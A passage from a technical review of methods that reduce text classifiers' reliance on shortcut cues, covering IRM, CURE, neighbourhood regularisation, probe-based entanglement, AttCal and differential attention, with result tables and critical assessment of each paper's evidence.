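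The method can fail in large networks. If a network fits every training example almost perfectly, the derivative is close to zero whatever the network relies on, so the penalty can't separate shortcuts from real rules. Differences in class proportions cause another problem. If one website published mostly negative reviews and the other mostly positive ones, the best decision threshold would differ between them, and the penalty could discourage the network from using good evidence.

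### Three ways to generate a shortcut

Grunenwald and colleagues tested IRM by training only a linear head on a frozen DistilBERT, which avoids the problem with large networks. The models classified Amazon book reviews as helpful or not, news articles by topic (four in total), and film descriptions as thriller or romance. The researchers created the shortcuts in three ways.

A **label-generated** shortcut is caused by the label. The researchers first flipped 20% of the training labels to make the rest of the text a less reliable guide to them. They then inserted a word such as "moon" or "sun" before common words like "the". The inserted word matched the label in 70% of the texts in one environment and 90% in the other.

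A **confounded** shortcut arises when a hidden factor affects both the label and the text. In the "Tuesday" example, the website determines both how negative the reviews are and when they appear. In the experiment, a hidden variable changed some labels, and an inserted word indicated its value with an error rate of 1% or 10%.

**Selection** creates a shortcut through the choice of texts, without changing any of them. For the film descriptions, the researchers chose texts so that short thrillers and long romances made up 70% of one environment and 90% of the other.

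At test time, they reversed each shortcut completely. The table shows accuracy in per cent under reversal, and the points that IRM lost on familiar data, where the shortcut still held:

| Data | Shortcut | Ordinary training | IRM | Loss on familiar data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Book reviews | Label-generated | 11.7 | 67.2 | 5.6 |
| Book reviews | Confounded | 50.1 | 63.8 | 3.6 |
| Book reviews | Selection | 54.4 | 72.1 | 5.5 |
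| News | Label-generated | 41.7 | 79.8 | 4.1 |
| News | Confounded | 24.4 | 69.9 | 11.7 |
| News | Selection | 75.6 | 83.6 | 4.5 |
| Film descriptions | Label-generated | 14.7 | 72.8 | 2.2 |
| Film descriptions | Confounded | 62.2 | 69.1 | 2.2 |
| Film descriptions | Selection | 20.9 | 70.1 | 7.8 |

IRM performed best in all nine settings, by 6.9 to 58.1 points. It needs the two environments to differ, but a small difference was often enough for it to help.

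The size of the gains depends on how the experiments were designed. Completely reversing the shortcuts is the worst case for ordinary training. The researchers also chose λ by accuracy under reversed shortcuts, which a practitioner could not measure. The flipped labels favoured IRM too. Without them, in the tuning runs on news with a label-generated shortcut, ordinary training scored 80.7% and IRM with the chosen λ scored 73.3%. The confounding results are the least secure, because ordinary training beat IRM in all 12 confounding settings of those tuning runs.

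### Gender and actors' names

Grunenwald and colleagues also tested a less artificial cue, gender in biographies. They paired a mostly male profession with a mostly female one and selected biographies so that gender matched the stereotype in 99% of one training environment and 80% of the other. They flipped a quarter of the training labels to make gender a competitive cue. At test time, every biography went against the stereotype. Across ten pairs of professions, accuracy averaged 43.35% after ordinary training and 78.78% with IRM, and IRM improved accuracy on every pair.

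Ordinary training did worst on similar professions, because the rest of the biography is less help in telling them apart. Its accuracy averaged 28.3% on the five most similar pairs and 58.4% on the five least similar. For attorneys and paralegals, IRM raised accuracy only from 8.4% to 47.1%, which is below chance, so the head probably still used gender.

On ActorCorr, the film reviews with planted actors' names, the strongest penalty narrowed the gap between reviews whose name agreed with the sentiment (72.6% accuracy) and those whose name conflicted with it (67.1%), but it lowered accuracy on clean reviews from 75.9% to 71.6%. The penalty also affected the two names differently. At λ = 75, a misleading name no longer lowered accuracy on positive reviews but still lowered it by 12.4 points on negative ones. At λ = 100, a misleading name raised accuracy on positive reviews, so the head had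 begun to treat the name as evidence for the opposite sentiment.

Earlier tests with natural environments were less encouraging. Grunenwald and colleagues cite WILDS, a 2021 benchmark of real-world shifts, on which IRM had no consistent advantage over ordinary training. Another 2021 study treated MultiNLI's genres of writing as environments and found little benefit. IRM did better on MultiNLI when the researchers built environments that differed in how common a known bias was, so someone may need to know the shortcut in advance to divide the data usefully.

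### The outside information each method needs

| Method | What someone must supply |
|---|---|
| DFR | Held-out texts labelled for class and cue, with examples of every combination |
| DFR with UNMASK's groups | A language model to propose cues, and cues that a short program can detect |
| AFR and CCR | No cue labels, but enough texts in which the shortcut misleads the first classifier |
| Product of experts | A simple model that captures the shortcut and little else |
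| IRM | Environments in which the shortcut varies in strength and the relevant evidence does not |

Kirichenko and colleagues note that nearly all methods for reducing dependence on irrelevant input, including those that train without group labels, use group-labelled data to tune their settings. They argue that anyone who has such data should also train the final layer on it.

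## Added modules that filter embeddings or attention

Retraining the final layer changes how a classifier weighs the encoder's output, but not the output itself. Other methods change the hidden representation or the attention weights by adding modules to the network or terms to the training loss. A linear head can cancel a fixed linear correction such as Bulgakov's rescaling by using larger weights, but it can't generally cancel a nonlinear module.

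### Separating the topic from the rest

Zhou and colleagues found that a classifier can treat a whole topic, such as food, as a sign of a positive review. In *CURE*, Kocak, Yang and colleagues (2025) try to remove the topic from the hidden representation. They first use GPT-4o to label each review with one word for its main concept, then to merge these words into a shorter list.

The encoder stays frozen and turns each review into a vector x. CURE adds small networks after the encoder and trains them in stages:

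1. A concept classifier learns to predict the concept from x and then stays fixed.
2. A content extractor turns x into a second vector, x′, which should keep everything except the concept.
3. A debiasing module g learns to produce nearly the same output for x and x′.
4. A classification head learns to predict the label from g(x).

The extractor's loss is

L = Σ p(c) ln[p(c) / (1/K)^τ] + λ‖r(x′) − x‖²

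Here p(c) is the probability the concept classifier gives to concept c when it reads x′, K is the number of concepts, and τ and λ are constants. The first term is lowest when every concept gets the same probability. With two concepts and τ = 1, it is 0.37 for probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and zero for 0.5 and 0.5. Kocak and colleagues say τ controls the strength of this term, but τ only adds the constant τ ln K to the loss, so it does not affect training.

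In the second term, r is a reversal network that tries to rebuild x from x′. Without it, the extractor could return the same vector for every review, which would hide the concept but also lose all other information. Leaving out r lowered RoBERTa's accuracy on Yelp reviews from 91.50% to 79.75%, and lowered accuracy by 0.5 to 3.2 points in the other five combinations of encoder and dataset.

The debiasing module is trained with the loss max(0, 1 − cos(g(x), g(x′)) − M), where cos is the cosine similarity of the two outputs and M is a margin. If the cosine is 0.7, the loss is 0.2 with a margin of 0.1 and zero with a margin of 0.3, so a larger margin lets more of the concept through. A second version of the loss pushes the two outputs apart, for people who want to keep the shortcut because they will use the classifier on texts with the same bias.

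The extractor can satisfy both parts of its loss without removing the concept. Suppose the concept classifier uses only the second of three coordinates, and the extractor turns (a, b, 0) into (a, 0, b). The concept classifier can't detect the concept, and the reversal network can rebuild x perfectly by moving b back, but x′ still contains the concept. Ravfogel and colleagues had a similar problem when erasing gender. Training a new concept classifier on x′ would show how much of the concept is left, but Kocak and colleagues don't report this test. In the last stage, they also train g together with the head, using ordinary cross-entropy on the biased reviews, so g could relearn the shortcut.

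### Where the ten points come from

Kocak and colleagues trained on the reviews whose concepts were most informative about sentiment and tested on those whose concepts were least informative. The baseline was the same encoder with ordinary fine-tuning.

| Dataset | Encoder | Accuracy, baseline | Accuracy, CURE | F1, baseline | F1, CURE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | DistilBERT | 81.67 | 84.00 | 82.20 | 84.36 |
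| IMDB | MPNet | 79.33 | 81.50 | 80.19 | 81.22 |
| IMDB | RoBERTa | 78.83 | 83.50 | 74.85 | 84.51 |
| Yelp | DistilBERT | 89.75 | 92.00 | 90.44 | 92.12 |
| Yelp | MPNet | 89.00 | 90.75 | 88.30 | 90.68 |
| Yelp | RoBERTa | 89.25 | 91.50 | 89.64 | 91.33 |

CURE did better in all six comparisons, mostly by about two points of accuracy. The scores are all multiples of 1/600 on IMDB and 1/400 on Yelp, which suggests test sets of about 600 and 400 examples. The standard error of a single score would then be about 1.5 points, so the agreement between the six comparisons is better evidence than any one of them.

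RoBERTa's gain of almost ten points of F1 on IMDB comes mostly from labelling more reviews positive. The test set has equal numbers of positive and negative reviews, so the error rates can be calculated from accuracy and F1. The baseline recognised about 63% of positive reviews and called 5% of negative ones positive. With CURE, these figures were 90% and 23%. If the baseline's scores for each class follow bell curves of equal width, moving its decision threshold would have brought its accuracy to within a fraction of a point of CURE's. Finding that threshold would require labelled reviews on the new topics, which CURE didn't use.

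Kocak and colleagues call the method unsupervised because nobody has to list the shortcuts. But CURE uses GPT-4o's concept labels to determine what to remove, so it would miss a shortcut that isn't a topic. People who rated 20 of these labels for accuracy gave them an average of 4.31 out of 5 on Yelp and 3.81 on IMDB. The experiments cover only shortcuts, not added noise. The test reviews lack the topics that were tied to the label in training, which is a milder test than reversing the link between topic and label.

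### Keeping words near their old neighbours

In *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Text Classification with Neighborhood Analysis*, Chew, Lin and colleagues (2023) studied how fine-tuning changes a word's representation. They filtered Amazon reviews so that every training review containing "book" was positive and every one containing "movie" was negative. They then fine-tuned RoBERTa, encoded each word in its vocabulary separately, and listed the words whose vectors made the smallest angles with the vector for "movie".

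Before fine-tuning, the neighbours of "movie" included "film", "music" and "picture", but afterwards they included "disappointing", "flawed" and "fooled". "Book" had moved next to "perfect" and "remarkable". The encoder represented neutral words much like words of praise or complaint, so the classification head was unlikely to distinguish them.

The remedy is to limit how much training changes the encoder. One penalty adds up the cosine distances between each token's current vector and the vector that the pretrained encoder gives it. Another adds up the squared changes in the encoder's weights, Σ(θᵢ − θ⁰ᵢ)², where θ⁰ᵢ is the pretrained value of weight i. The researchers also tried freezing the encoder, and prompt tuning, which freezes the encoder but trains extra vectors fed to it along with the text.

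In this table, "biased" means test texts filtered like the training texts, and "cue" means unfiltered test texts that contain a cue word. For the Jigsaw comments, the cue word was "people".

| Training | Amazon, biased | Amazon, cue | Jigsaw, biased | Jigsaw, cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 95.7 | 53.3 | 86.5 | 50.3 |
| Frozen encoder | 89.5 | 77.3 | 75.3 | 70.3 |
| Penalty on token vectors | 92.9 | 85.7 | 78.9 | 73.4 |
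| Penalty on weights | 95.3 | 91.3 | 84.8 | 80.9 |
| Prompt tuning | 94.2 | 92.9 | 82.5 | 78.2 |
| New head on unbiased texts | 93.4 | 88.9 | 85.9 | 78.0 |
| All training on unbiased texts | 94.8 | 95.6 | 85.2 | 82.2 |

Penalising changes in the weights worked better on cue texts than retraining the head on as many unbiased texts as there were biased ones, even though the penalty method used no unbiased texts. These results complicate the hypothesis behind deep feature reweighting that only the head needs correcting.

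The method uses the pretrained encoder, which was trained without the labels, to determine what is irrelevant, so nobody has to name a cue. It probably protects the classifier by keeping words close to their original neighbours. Reviews containing "film" were not filtered, so they include both praise and complaints. If "movie" stays close to "film", a head that treats "movie" as negative will also misclassify many reviews of films during training. The choice of words helped too. The researchers picked "book" and "movie" partly because they were close together in the original encoder, which makes it hard for a head to associate them with opposite labels. The method might protect less against a cue with no everyday neighbours, such as the rare quotation mark that Du and colleagues planted.

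Freezing the encoder, with no other change, raised accuracy on the Amazon cue texts by 24 points. CURE also keeps its encoder frozen, so some of its gain may come from freezing if the encoder in the fine-tuned baseline wasn't frozen. Comparing CURE with a plain head on the same frozen encoder would show whether it does.

Chew and colleagues also used the change in a word's neighbours to find natural cues. In Jigsaw, the word that changed most was "Canada", whose neighbours went from "Spain" and "Australia" to insults. In each of three datasets, three human judges considered five or six of the ten highest-ranked words unrelated to the label. The method has not been tested on noise.

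### The angle between the label and the shortcut

*Measuring and Mitigating Shortcut Reliance in Language Models with Probe-Based Representation Entanglement* (Singh, 2026), a student workshop paper at the ACL conference, proposes a number that should show when a shortcut is doing harm. One linear probe learns to predict the label from a layer's hidden representations, and another learns to predict the shortcut. The measure is the absolute cosine of the angle between their weight vectors. If the label probe points along (1, 0) and the shortcut probe along (0.6, 0.8), the entanglement is 0.6. If the vectors are at right angles, it is zero.

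Singh fine-tuned Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 models, each with about a billion parameters. The experiments covered three shortcuts, two of them artificial. In the first, negative film-review sentences were in capitals and positive ones in lower case. In the second, a speaker number at the start of each sentence matched its sentiment. The third was word overlap in MultiNLI, with the dataset's three labels reduced to entailment and non-entailment.

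The training penalty discourages correlation between the last layer's projections onto the two probe directions. It has a weight of 0.1 in the loss, and training refreshes the probes every ten steps on a small set of examples in which the shortcut is balanced. These examples need shortcut labels, so someone has to name the shortcut first. Just Train Twice, the comparison method, trains a second time with more weight on the first model's errors. These are accuracies on test data without the shortcut, or with it balanced, after training in which 99% of the examples followed it:

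| Shortcut | Model | Ordinary | Penalty | Just Train Twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals | Llama | 69.6 | 79.6 | 67.9 |
| Capitals | Gemma | 61.2 | 71.2 | 62.7 |
| Speaker number | Llama | 86.0 | 85.8 | 88.1 |
| Speaker number | Gemma | 88.2 | 88.0 | 88.9 |
| Word overlap | Llama | 80.2 | 90.2 | 81.6 |
| Word overlap | Gemma | 81.3 | 91.3 | 81.6 |

Just Train Twice had few errors to upweight, since Llama's first training run on capitals misclassified only 7 of 10,000 examples. The penalty's gains are harder to explain. All four are exactly 10.0 points, across two models and two unrelated shortcuts, and both losses are exactly 0.2. Separate training runs would rarely agree so closely, and the paper doesn't discuss it. The figures for other random seeds don't resolve the doubt, because the extra curves are labeled "illustrative". The result needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

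A classifier can depend on a shortcut whose direction is perpendicular to the label's, because a head can put weight on both directions at once. In the film-review example, "dull" and "Tuesday" lie on perpendicular axes, so the entanglement is zero, but the classifier still predicts the label associated with "Tuesday" whenever the two words indicate different labels. This contradicts Singh's conclusion that a shortcut does harm when its direction lines up with the label's, and that a model can store it safely at right angles.

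In Singh's measurements, too, low entanglement is weak evidence that a shortcut is harmless. In the smaller runs that varied the share of biased examples, Llama lost 30 points without the speaker number and 15 without helpful word overlap, yet its entanglement during training lay between about 0.09 and 0.15 in both cases. The experiments test shortcuts but not noise.

### Rewarding attention to decisive words

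Switching off an attention head can remove useful evidence along with the cue, so some researchers try to change where the heads attend. Liu (2025, revised 2026) does this in *Calibrating Transformer Attention via Task-Space Sensitivity Feedback* by deleting words and measuring the effect. The method, AttCal, trains only the matrices that compute attention, which make up 3.2% of RoBERTa's weights.

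AttCal randomly picks a few tokens to delete, using the attention weights as probabilities. A small feedback network, trained on the labelled texts, turns the original text and the shortened text into vectors of length one. The distance between the vectors is the reward. A policy gradient, a standard technique from reinforcement learning, then raises the attention weights of the deleted tokens in proportion to the reward.

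Suppose "film", "was" and "dull" have attention weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and deleting each one moves the vector by 0.1, 0 and 0.9 respectively. These movements are the rewards, and their average, weighted by attention, is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.23. Each token's score before the softmax changes in proportion to its weight times the difference between its reward and this average, which gives −0.065 for "film", −0.069 for "was" and +0.134 for "dull". This shifts attention toward "dull", whose deletion moves the vector most.

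Liu describes the goal as attention proportional to each token's importance, but the average reward is highest when all the attention is on the most important token. A second term in the reward may limit this concentration by subtracting a penalty when a deletion raises the classification loss, as deleting a decisive word usually does. Liu observed some concentration, since accuracy on AG News, a collection of news articles in four categories, dropped sharply when the most-attended token was missing.

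The largest gains are for general language models. On SST-2, Llama 2 7B rose from 68.2% to 83.2% and Llama 3 8B from 75.2% to 84.0%. The paper's abstract gives a 15.8-point gain for Llama 3, but its table gives 8.8. The comparisons also favor AttCal because the baselines, described as the "original version" of each model, probably had no training on the task. Llama 2's baseline scored 57.5% on AG News, where a fine-tuned RoBERTa scores about 92%. The gains therefore probably combine the benefits of labelled examples and better attention.

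The comparison is fairer with RoBERTa, where AttCal gained 0.25 points on AG News, 2.40 on IMDB and 0.95 on SST-2. Another table in the paper lists AttCal with RoBERTa at 84.8% on AG News instead of 92.12%, with no explanation of the difference.

Liu names three limits of AttCal. Deleting a few tokens from a repetitive text may change nothing, because the same evidence appears elsewhere. The feedback is unreliable if the classification head is unreliable. The result also depends on how much the method deletes, which can determine whether AttCal improves accuracy. For Qwen3 8B on AG News, accuracy was 86.2% at the smallest setting (k = 3) but between 81.3% and 83.0% at settings of 10 to 20, compared with 83.1% without AttCal.

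Liu tested AttCal only on benchmarks without added noise or planted shortcuts. It might help with noise, since deleting an unrelated sentence should barely move the feedback vector. It doesn't protect against shortcuts, because the feedback network learns from the same labels. In the film-review example, deleting "Tuesday" changes the classifier's score by 5.9 and deleting "dull" changes it by 2.8, so AttCal would move attention towards "Tuesday".

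### Subtracting one attention map from another

Softmax gives every token a positive weight, so a head in a long text spends some attention on irrelevant tokens whatever it does. Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Differential Transformer*, compute two sets of attention weights in each head and subtract one from the other:

(softmax(Q₁K₁ᵀ/√d) − λ softmax(Q₂K₂ᵀ/√d)) V

Q₁ and K₁ are one group of queries and keys, Q₂ and K₂ are another, V holds the values, and d is the dimension of the keys. λ is learned and shared by all the heads in a layer. Its initial value is 0.2 in the first layer and close to 0.8 in deep layers. The idea comes from differential amplifiers in electronics, which cancel interference that reaches both inputs equally.

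With λ = 0.5 and three tokens, the subtraction can work like this:

| Token | First map | Second map | Difference | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "dull" | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.45 | 90% |
| "on" | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.00 | 0% |
| "Tuesday" | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 10% |

The share of "dull" rises from 50% to 90%. If the second map had given "on" more than 0.4, the final weight of "on" would be negative, which ordinary attention doesn't allow.

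Only the training loss guides which tokens the head cancels. If "Tuesday" predicts the label better than "dull", training can just as well produce a first map of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4 and a second map of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Subtracting half the second map from the first then leaves 0.05, 0.10 and 0.35, so "Tuesday" has 70% of the total.

Ye and colleagues tested robustness on language models with about 3 billion parameters, which they trained from scratch. In one test, the text contained six sentences that each assigned a number to a city, and the model had to recall two of the numbers. The differential model was right 85% of the time, compared with 55% for the ordinary one. The differential model was also better at classifying texts from examples in its prompt, with average gains of 5.2 to 21.6 points on four datasets, and the order of the examples affected it less. These tests measure distraction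 by irrelevant context, which is a kind of noise, and none of them involves a trained classifier or a shortcut.

*Understanding Differential Transformer Unchains Pretrained Self-Attentions* (2025) reports that differential attention has as many parameters as ordinary attention but needs considerably more computation and memory in practice.

### Differential attention in classifiers

Subtracting one attention map from the other can also make a network more sensitive to small changes in its input. Takahashi, Yamabe and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness*, calculate how much such changes move the difference between the two maps. If both maps are equally sensitive and λ is 0.8, a change that moves them in the same direction moves the difference 0.2 times as much as it moves one map, while a change that moves them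 in opposite directions moves it 1.8 times as much. Differential attention relies on the first effect to cancel noise, but an attacker can search for changes that produce the second.

In experiments on image classifiers, differential attention was usually at least as easy to fool as ordinary attention. Networks with more differential layers resisted small attacks better, but the advantage faded as the attacks got stronger. The attacks were changes to images chosen to do the most damage, unlike random typos and stray sentences in text.

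For text, Ghoshal, Buckchash and colleagues (2026), in *NDT*, trained small classifiers on four sentiment datasets. They doubted that subtraction was the reason for the gains and also built a version that adds the second map instead. This table gives accuracies for the version with two maps and an added weight between 0 and 1:

| Dataset | Ordinary attention | Subtracting | Adding |
|---|---|---|---|
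| IMDB | 83.99 | 84.20 | 85.56 |
| SST-2 | 90.85 | 91.53 | 91.74 |
| Yelp, five ratings | 60.73 | 60.50 | 60.36 |
| Financial tweets | 81.99 | 82.33 | 80.90 |

Subtraction changed accuracy by less than 0.7 points on every dataset, and its gain on the tweets was four more correct classifications out of 1,194 in the test set. Adding did better than subtracting on two datasets and worse on the other two. The researchers tried twelve variants of their method and emphasise the best one for each dataset, which makes the method look more consistent than it is.

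They also let some networks learn the sign of the second map's weight. When the weight was limited to between −1 and 1, the first layer subtracted the second map, with a weight of about −0.20 on three of the four datasets. When the weight had no limits, the same layer added the map. A weight that hardly differs between film reviews and financial tweets probably stayed near its starting value, so it gives little evidence about whether adding or subtracting suits the task.

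Clean sentiment data is a poor test of whether filtering helps, because most words in a short review are either relevant or harmless. Ghoshal and colleagues added no noise or shortcuts to their data. Bulgakov's padded question pairs would be a better test of noise, and the film reviews with planted actors' names would test shortcuts.
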